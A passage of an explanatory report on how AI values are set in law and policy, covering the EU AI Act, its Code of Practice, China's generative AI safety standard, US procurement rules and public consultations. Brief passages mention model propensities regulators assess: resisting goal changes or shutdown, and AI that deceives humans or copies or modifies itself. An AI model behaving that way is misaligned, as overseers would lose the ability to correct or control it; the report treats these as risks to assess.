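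The value became narrower as it was turned into law. In 2019 it included the autonomy of everyone who interacts with AI, but Article 14 is about the person in charge of the system. A hospital could comply fully by letting the doctor overrule the system, even if the doctor never asked what the patient wanted. Other parts of the Act protect some of what Article 14 leaves out. For example, they ban harmful manipulation and let people demand an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. But the patient's own choice, which was the main point of autonomy in the World Economic Forum's example, depends mostly on medical law.

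It is also doubtful whether human supervisors can do what the law expects of them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the role, and that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. Article 14 mentions automation bias, so lawmakers knew of the problem, but a doctor who is aware of the bias can still have it.

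The Act doesn't specify how much training is enough or how many errors a supervisor should catch. It leaves those details to a harmonised standard, and systems that meet the standard would be presumed to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, cover human oversight, logging and transparency in draft standard 18229-1.

### Red lines

Some rights advocates think certain uses of AI are so harmful that no amount of oversight would make them acceptable. A red line bans such a use outright, and is the closest thing in AI policy to a right that no benefit can outweigh.

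The expert group considered red lines in 2018 and dropped them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, gave his account in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, an April 2019 newspaper article. He and a colleague had spent months drafting a list of things that Europe should never do with AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the chair first asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines have a section on "critical concerns" instead.

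Metzinger blamed the group's membership. By his count, only four of the 52 members were ethicists, while industry was heavily represented. This is one account, from a participant who lost the argument, but the published text confirms that the wording changed. He still thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world. The group did recommend one ban in June 2019, on the mass scoring of individuals.

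Article 5 of the AI Act now prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV
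- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to work out someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things
- live facial recognition and similar identification by the police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack

The amending law of July 2026 adds bans covering AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026. A company that violates Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

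Of the three red lines that Metzinger describes, the Act prohibits only social scoring. It does not apply to military AI, so it does not ban autonomous weapons. It also does not ban AI that humans cannot control, although it regulates that risk in other ways. The Act's prohibitions are still much firmer than anything in the Council of Europe's treaty, which only requires a state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on certain uses.

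Article 5 shows how hard it is to write an absolute rule. Most of its bans depend on a judgement, such as whether harm is "significant" or treatment "unjustified", and the ban on live identification has several exceptions. Regulators therefore have to interpret these bans much as they would any other requirement.

### Misalignment in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

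The Code is one of the few policy documents to treat alignment in the technical sense. It distinguishes systemic risks from their sources. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The sources include a model's "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate propensities, along with discriminatory bias and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

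The separation matters because a model could do what its user intends and still violate someone else's rights. It corresponds roughly to Gabriel's division between the technical and normative parts of alignment. The Code doesn't list human values, but it gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with them. Here the drafters took the content of "values" from existing law, as supporters of the human rights view recommend.

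A company does not breach the Code merely because its model is misaligned. It has to consider whether the misalignment could lead to a systemic risk, such as humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. It then has to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, partly by testing the model, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk. The company writes those criteria itself but must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

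### Whether standards bodies should make value choices

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies and committees. They have long written standards for products like toys and lifts, where the main concern is physical injury. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the AI Act's requirements concern fundamental rights, with which these bodies have little experience, and that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards. Companies can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, but most civil society groups can't. The European Parliament has no veto over the outcome.

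Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt developed the objection in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They argue that a standard on fairness or transparency raises hard moral questions that technical knowledge cannot settle, and that the committee writing it lacks the democratic authority to answer them. The committee could instead include only what everybody already agrees on, as standards bodies have often done, but then each developer decides the rest and the standard gives a false sense of safety.

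Human oversight illustrates the dilemma. If the standard required the supervising doctor to catch at least 90% of the system's errors, the committee would be deciding how much risk patients must bear. If the standard required only training and a stop button, the provider and the hospital would set that level of risk without having to tell anyone.

Defenders of the EU's system have several replies:

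- Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company may show in some other way that it complies with the law.
- The Commission requests the standards and checks them before they take legal effect. Member states and the Parliament can object, though the Commission makes the final decision.
- If a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications" to use in its place.
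- The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental groups in the committees.
- The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to those at issue in a case about toy safety.

The first reply is weak in practice, because a company that ignores the standard must prove compliance itself, without the legal presumption its competitors have. The Commission's power to step in is a better answer because it gives a public body the final choice, provided that its officials notice the moral question inside a technical document and are willing to reject years of work over it.

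Laux and his colleagues suggest instead that standards should require developers to test their systems in specified ways and publish the results. The provider of the diagnostic system would report how often doctors caught its mistakes in trials, and each hospital would judge whether that was good enough. This would make the value choice visible and move it closer to the people affected. But a hospital is not a democratic body either, and patients would still need some way to influence its decision.

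The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, did not begin until that October. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Even a finished standard creates no presumption of compliance until the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

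The Commission gave the delay as its main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. Under the July 2026 law, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, education, policing and public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. The postponed duties include risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. From the same dates, public bodies that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

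The EU has declared that it will apply the Council of Europe's treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the postponement also delays much of what the EU has promised under the treaty. Until December 2027, anyone an algorithm wrongly flags for benefit fraud must rely mainly on data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights, as the opponents of SyRI did.

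## Values set by each state

The Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act are based on rights that people hold regardless of their government's views. On another view, each political community may decide which values AI must follow on its territory or in its public services. China applies this view to chatbots and other generative AI available to the public, although it also adopted UNESCO's common list of values. The United States applies it to the language models that federal agencies buy.

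### From core socialist values to 31 risks

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research that the public cannot use. Article 4 requires respect for the "core socialist values", twelve values that the Communist Party put forward in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It also bans content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and sets duties on discrimination, business ethics, other people's rights, and accuracy.

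The authorities then specified what Article 4 requires. The first version, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came out in February 2024 and set out how providers should assess their services before filing them with the government. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and has been in force since 1 November 2025. State bodies, universities and companies drafted it, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

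The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, so companies may in principle ignore it. But doing so would be risky, because the standard supports the official filing required of services that can influence public opinion. Europe's harmonised standards are in a similar position.

The standard divides the risks in training data and output into 31 types:

- **Violations of core socialist values (8 types).** These include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
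- **Discrimination (9 types).** The grounds include ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health.
- **Commercial violations (5 types).** Examples are infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets and competing unfairly.
- **Violations of other people's rights (7 types).** Examples are endangering someone's physical or mental health, defaming them and invading their privacy.
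- **Failure to meet the needs of specific services (2 types).** These are grossly inaccurate content and content that is no help to the user, in areas such as medical information and psychological counselling.

The five groups closely follow the five parts of Article 4, so a reader can trace each test back to the law. Much of the list covers subjects that European regulators also have rules on, such as discrimination, privacy and defamation. The first group is the distinctive one, and it is narrower than its name suggests. None of its eight types concerns prosperity or friendship. The drafters turned positive ideals into a list of forbidden content, which is much easier to check.

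The list is also almost entirely about content. The 2024 version told providers to watch for long-term risks from AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but none of the 31 types covers these risks.

### Limits on training data, output and refusals

A provider must sample each source of training data, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider samples again after collection and may not train on the data if the share is above 5%. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means containing any of the first 29 risk types, which are all but the two about specific services.

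The limit applies to whole sources, so a provider that finds 6% of a discussion forum unacceptable must also give up the other 94%. Political forums are more likely to fail than cooking sites, so the rule probably removes some of the most varied writing on politics. The provider must still filter all the training data it keeps. In the suggested test of the filtered data, at least 96% of a sample checked by hand and at least 98% of a sample checked by software should be acceptable.

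Providers that use data from outside mainland China, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard does not specify a ratio.

The standard's main limit on output requires at least 90% of sampled answers to contain none of the 31 risks. A provider could reach 90% by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics, so the standard restricts refusals too. The chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal and unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. The test questions it should answer cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

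This rule gives users more answers, but perhaps not much more information, because the answers must still avoid the 31 risks, one of which is harming the national image. A chatbot asked about a famine under Mao would normally have to answer, but in a way that an assessor would not consider damaging to China.

### The test and its arithmetic

Appendix B describes how to check all this. For the model's output, the assessor would do roughly the following:

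1. Build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Build classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, for all 31 risks.
2. Write at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. Each type of risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.
3. Draw at least 1,000 of the questions at random and have people judge the model's answers. Draw at least 1,000 for a second check with keywords and classifiers. The model has to reach 90% in both.
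4. Draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. It should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The standard labels this appendix "for reference", so another method may be acceptable, although the main text refers to the appendix for the 90% test. The refusal percentages appear only in the appendix. Under the 2024 version, a provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency.

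Suppose people judge 1,000 answers and accept 910 of them. The estimated rate is 91%, and its standard error is the square root of 0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 89.2% to 92.8%. The interval includes rates below 90%, so the sample does not establish whether the model would meet the 90% threshold on all the questions the test is supposed to represent. The model passes anyway, because the standard defines the rate as the proportion of acceptable content in the sample.

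Mistakes are fairly common this close to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 89% would get 900 or more acceptable answers about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 91% would fall short about one time in eight. The second check makes a lucky pass less likely. An assessor who wanted the whole interval above 90% could require about 918 acceptable answers out of 1,000. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point at a rate of 91% would take over 3,100 questions, more than the minimum bank contains.

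Averaging is a bigger problem than sampling error. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 50 on gender discrimination, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The test gives the same weight to an insult, an invasion of privacy and a call for terrorism.

The assessor writes questions for each risk, so they should produce far more failures than ordinary questions about homework or recipes. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that the Chinese government tolerates one unlawful answer in ten in everyday use.

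It is hard to know how strictly the authorities apply the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, is unsure whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What the US government will buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that developers had built ideology into their models, especially "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). In one of the order's examples, an unnamed model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them.

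Federal agencies may now buy only those large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

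The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had to turn these principles into purchasing rules. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
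- a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for instance when the public will use the model. It might ask for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. It might also ask which answers the vendor's filters block and how the vendor tests for bias. One method in the memorandum uses pairs of political prompts. A tester could ask for a speech in favour of a Republican tax plan, then one in favour of a Democratic plan, and compare how willing and helpful the model is each time.

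Agencies can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That would include changes made for China's standard or the EU's AI Act. Read literally, it would also include changes made for US state laws.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They must put the principles into new contracts and should add them to existing ones where practicable. If a vendor violates the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract. The executive order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. The rules do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there too.

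The memorandum sets no numerical threshold like China's 90%. Each agency collects documents and decides for itself whether a model is truthful and neutral enough. In *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum mainly as imposing transparency, documentation and disclosure duties. That reading is fair, because the executive order directed OMB to let vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A developer might therefore be able to keep a political slant if it discloses it, though this would be hard to reconcile with the demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

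### The unfinished revision of the NIST framework

The administration also set out to change the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published it in January 2023 after Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months.

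The framework helps organisations manage risk through four functions. Organisations "govern" by setting policies and responsibilities, "map" a system's context and possible harms, "measure" the risks and "manage" them. The framework also lists what makes a system trustworthy, including safety, transparency, privacy and fairness "with harmful biases managed". It sets no thresholds, so each company chooses its own.

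The White House published an AI Action Plan on the same day as the executive order. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan called for government to buy AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the framework.

NIST has been slow to do this. In August 2026 its online copy of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress", and no revision seems to have come out by November. The original text therefore remains current, including its recommendation that organisations prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. A revision would clearly have to remove that recommendation, but it is less clear what would happen to the framework's more general references to "equitable"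 technology and "inequitable outcomes".

In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The associations valued it as a common language across jurisdictions, and many companies had invested heavily in using it. If the government made only the deletions in the Action Plan, the four functions would probably remain, and most companies' procedures would change little.

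### Why a state might have this authority

The argument in the executive order is that buyers can choose what they buy. A government that wants an assistant for its tax office has to decide how the assistant should answer taxpayers, and it has no obvious reason to leave this to the vendor. The order also states that, by the same argument, the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

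China's rules need a stronger argument because they cover services that companies sell to private citizens. A defender of state authority could draw one from *Spheres of Justice* (1983), in which the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that justice depends on what a community's members understand their shared goods to mean, so different communities can justly arrange their lives in different ways. The defender could then say that a chatbot might reasonably answer people in two countries differently if they understand insult, modesty or respect for the dead differently.

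Another argument is that, in practice, a company, often a foreign one, will decide what "fairness" or "privacy" requires if no government does. An elected government has the democratic authority that Laux and his colleagues found missing in standards committees, as well as courts and budgets to back its decisions.

These arguments support a government's claim to decide, but they do not show that its decisions are right. They are also weaker where citizens cannot dispute the government's account of their values. Walzer thought that when people disagree about shared meanings, justice requires institutions through which they can express the disagreement, and China's standard restricts one place where they might do so.

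### Censorship, reversal and contested words

There is a strong case for calling China's rules censorship. "Harming the national image" can cover true statements, and the people who decide what counts as harm answer to the government whose image is at stake. A defender can correctly reply that every state forbids some speech and that the standard requires chatbots to answer most political questions. But this ban mostly protects officials from criticism, unlike a ban on inciting terrorism, which protects people from violence.

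The White House has made this objection itself. Its Action Plan asked NIST to test Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and NIST (2026) lists this among its tasks. In September 2025, NIST's AI centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. The result needs independent confirmation because NIST is part of a rival government. It also shows that two states can disagree completely about alignment, since an answer that helps a model pass in China may count against it in the United States.

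The American rules restrict much less speech. They apply to government purchases, and anyone who dislikes the government's version of a model can use another. Critics worry that the rules will indirectly put pressure on developers, who may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies their largest customer than to maintain two. That is plausible, but vendors can adjust a model for government use with a separate system prompt or filters, which are allowed under the memorandum.

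American policy is also easier to reverse. In April 2025 OMB replaced the previous administration's memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, according to the Department of Energy's (2026) instructions to its purchasing staff. Vought's memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The administration also renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and later dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. A 2026 executive order then directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. NIST then renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, where it still listed the Risk Management Framework at the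 end of September.

Supporters could answer that voters are supposed to be able to change policy, and that values nobody can revise would be worse. Some rules also outlast a government. The 2025 order builds on one that Trump signed in 2020, which stayed in place under President Biden. China's rules have been steadier. Its 2025 standard keeps the 31 risk types and the 5% limit from the year before, but Chinese voters had no chance to change them. Frequent reversals burden developers. They may reasonably prefer to keep good records, which any government is likely to want, rather than retrain a model to suit the current government.

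The new terms are also as open to dispute as the ones they replace. The order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make up DEI, but psychologists study whether people have unconscious biases and how much these affect behaviour. If a federal employee asks a model about them, the truth-seeking principle directs the model to the research, including its uncertainties, but an official who follows the order's list might object that the answer incorporates ideology. OMB's memorandum is more even-handed because it repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", but it implements the order, which remains in force.

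"Mainstream perception", which Chinese providers must bring their models closer to, has the same weakness, as does "fairness" in the OECD's list. But a state can give an official the power to decide what such a term means in a particular case. A vendor that disagrees with a federal agency about neutrality can lose the contract, and a Chinese provider that disagrees with officials about the national image risks being unable to offer its service.

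This power is more effective over services than over the models behind them. DeepSeek publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of its models, so people abroad can run them without using a Chinese service. Those models may still carry some of the values that the Chinese government required, which the users' own governments did not choose. American agencies that obtain a model under a free, open-source licence do not have to apply Vought's contract rules to it, but he told them to check it against the two principles before using it.

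## Values drawn from the public and from more societies

Governments, standards committees and companies that choose values for AI rarely ask the public which values it would choose, even though governments usually claim to act for their citizens. Some critics therefore argue that a list of values counts as shared only if the people affected by AI had a say in it.

Supporters of public involvement give two main reasons. One is fairness, since people who have to live with a decision should have some control over it. Someone whom an algorithm flags for benefit fraud never chose to use the system and usually had no part in designing it. The other is that affected people know things experts don't. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes the child safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, who thinks civil society groups working with vulnerable people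 are the quickest to hear about abuses of AI.

Surveys can test part of the second reason. If experts and the public rank values similarly, asking the public will not change the list much, although it may still be the fair thing to do.

### How the public and practitioners rank values

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2022) asked three groups how important they found values such as fairness, privacy and safety. The groups were a representative sample of 743 people in the United States, 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks for pay) and 175 people who work on AI.

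The AI practitioners rated the values as less important than the representative sample did and emphasised different ones. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did. To the researchers' surprise, politically liberal people were especially likely to prioritise fairness, but people who reported experiencing discrimination were not.

This supports the worry that the people who build AI have different priorities from the public. It gives less support to the argument about knowledge, because political views predicted concern for fairness better than experience of unfairness did. The practitioner sample is also small, at 175 people. Even if it were random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for the representative sample. And people can rate every value as very important without giving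 anything up.

A choice experiment avoids this last problem by making people trade one value against another. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran one for *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* with 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They tested 11 principles that a 2019 review had found in 84 frameworks, describing each briefly in plain language. Fairness, for example, became "designed to be fair in operation".

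Each participant imagined either receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course. They then saw two AI systems, each with four of the principles drawn at random, and chose one. Each participant made 11 such choices, for a total of about 9,100.

The method assumes that each principle adds something to a system's appeal and that people usually pick the more appealing system. In the standard version, if V is the sum of what a system's principles add, the probability of choosing system A over system B is:

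P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that privacy adds 0.5 to a system's appeal and solidarity adds 0.1, and that the two systems are otherwise equally appealing. People would then choose the system with privacy about 60% of the time. Researchers work backwards from the choices to estimate how much each principle adds.

On average, people most favoured privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity ranked low. Preferences differed considerably between countries and between medical, financial and educational settings, which Carroll and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that one global framework will suit everyone.

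The averages, however, are fairly close to what the frameworks emphasise. The three favourites are all among the five principles that the 84 frameworks mention most often, and sustainability and solidarity are among the three they mention least. This is some evidence that expert lists do not badly misrepresent users, but it is limited because participants could choose only among the frameworks' eleven principles.

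The wording of the question may also have affected the result. Participants chose a system for their own treatment, loan or education, so they had more reason to think about their own privacy than about the environment or other people. They might choose differently when voting on what a public hospital should buy. Participants were also users, while many people affected by AI, like the benefit claimant, are not.

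The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by their patterns of choice. The largest, 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, meaning that somebody answers for what the system does. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they rely on regulators. This is reasonable, but people who found the descriptions too similar, or who got bored and clicked at random, would also show few preferences. The differences between countries also need caution, because the participants came from paid online panels and the Americans were on average about nine years older than the Chinese participants.

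### The consultation for the UN Global Dialogue

Neither survey included anyone in Africa, South America or South Asia. The United Nations reached many more countries when it prepared its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly set up the meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means giving countries the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The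 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

This split bears on whether governments can speak for their people on AI. If governments are the only group that puts capacity-building first, a framework they negotiate alone will probably give it more weight than other groups would. But the submissions came from people and organisations who knew about the consultation and had time to write, so they don't measure public opinion. A civil society group that works on AI safety is more likely to respond than a farmer. In one of these submissions, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) asked for members of the public around the world to be included in the debate.

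The two priorities also overlap. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, call capacity-building the foundation of AI governance, because a country cannot enforce safety rules without trained regulators, judges and auditors. For instance, a procurement office that can't test a system for bias has to trust the seller. Aneja and Gupta are more sceptical, objecting that the UN treats greater access to AI as good in itself, which hides the questions of who profits from its spread and whether it helps development.

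Governments also disagreed with one another. The statements from Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. But a short speech is weak evidence of what a government believes. Japan, for example, helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which focuses on human rights.

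### What the Dialogue produced

The main product was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which they released on 8 September 2026. It creates no duties. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
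- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate, and the UN is a suitable place to do it.

Human rights appear on this list even though some delegations left them out of their statements. The list reflects the co-chairs' own conclusions, which delegations did not have to adopt as a negotiated text. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

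A more specific result was a coalition of states and UN agencies on children's rights and AI. 5Rights, which had campaigned for the coalition, describes it in *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task because they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a UN review of its digital policies in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

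The Dialogue was widely attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk! reports over 4,200 participants from nearly 170. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

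The participants' influence is less clear. Five civil society coalitions complained in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that civil society had few chances to engage directly with governments. They also asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas.

### Development and safety in African strategies

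The priorities in the UN consultation resemble those in African governments' documents. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, and rated each for its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and specificity about implementation.

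All 13 countries' strategies rated "high" on development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Safety ratings varied much more. Nigeria and Morocco rated high, five countries rated in the middle, and Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low. Leaders' public statements could also differ from their country's strategy, as in Ethiopia, where the strategy rated medium to high on safety but the statements rated low.

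When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant harms that people already face, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy also includes "data colonialism", roughly the idea that foreign companies extract data from a country much as empires extracted raw materials. Few governments paid sustained attention to longer-term risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states and the weakening of human oversight.

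A government short of hospitals and electricity might reasonably put such risks second. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this explanation but argue that some of the harms are already occurring and that dependence on foreign technology is already growing. They also warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can carry out. Their ratings depend on a reader's judgement and cover only what governments publish, so they do not show what African citizens want. The ratings are still useful because a 2019 review of frameworks found none issued by African or South American bodies.

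### Ubuntu as a different starting point

More African participation could change the order in which frameworks list values. Some philosophers also want to change the frameworks' starting point. Most frameworks start from an individual with rights and interests, and cover how AI might harm or help that person. These philosophers would start instead from the relationships that make people who they are, an approach called relational ethics.

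The best-known example in AI policy is Ubuntu, a southern African tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's version, one of the more precise, right actions respect relationships in which people identify with one another and act for one another's good. Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), arguing that the field inherited a Western view of the person as a separate, rational individual and therefore overlooks how its systems affect communities.

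Suppose a city's fraud-detection system repeatedly sends investigators to one neighbourhood. Under an individual approach, the city would check whether the system treated each claimant lawfully and accurately, while under a relational approach it would also check how the investigations affect trust among neighbours and between the neighbourhood and the city. The city could do harm even if it handled everyone's data correctly. In the hospital example, a relational approach would tend to favour the family reading of autonomy.

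Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021) argues from relational ethics that designers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm and try to understand their situation before predicting their behaviour. A framework that adopted this principle might require an impact assessment to begin in the affected neighbourhood, whereas the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method makes consulting people optional.

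A community can oppress its members, and a family might use Ubuntu to justify overruling a daughter's medical choices. Metz can reply that forcing someone to conform is not acting for her good, so it fails his own standard. That works in theory, but a hospital still needs a rule for when the family insists it is acting for her good, and an individual right to refuse provides a clear one.

Africa has many religions and moral traditions, so it would also be a mistake to treat Ubuntu as the view of the whole continent. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the global dialogue* refers to Africa's "unique approach to AI development", but Iluobe and Selvan did not rate strategies on their moral traditions, so their study does not show whether governments share a moral tradition. Relational values and rights can also appear in the same document.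 The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, includes individual rights, rights of whole peoples, and duties to family and society.

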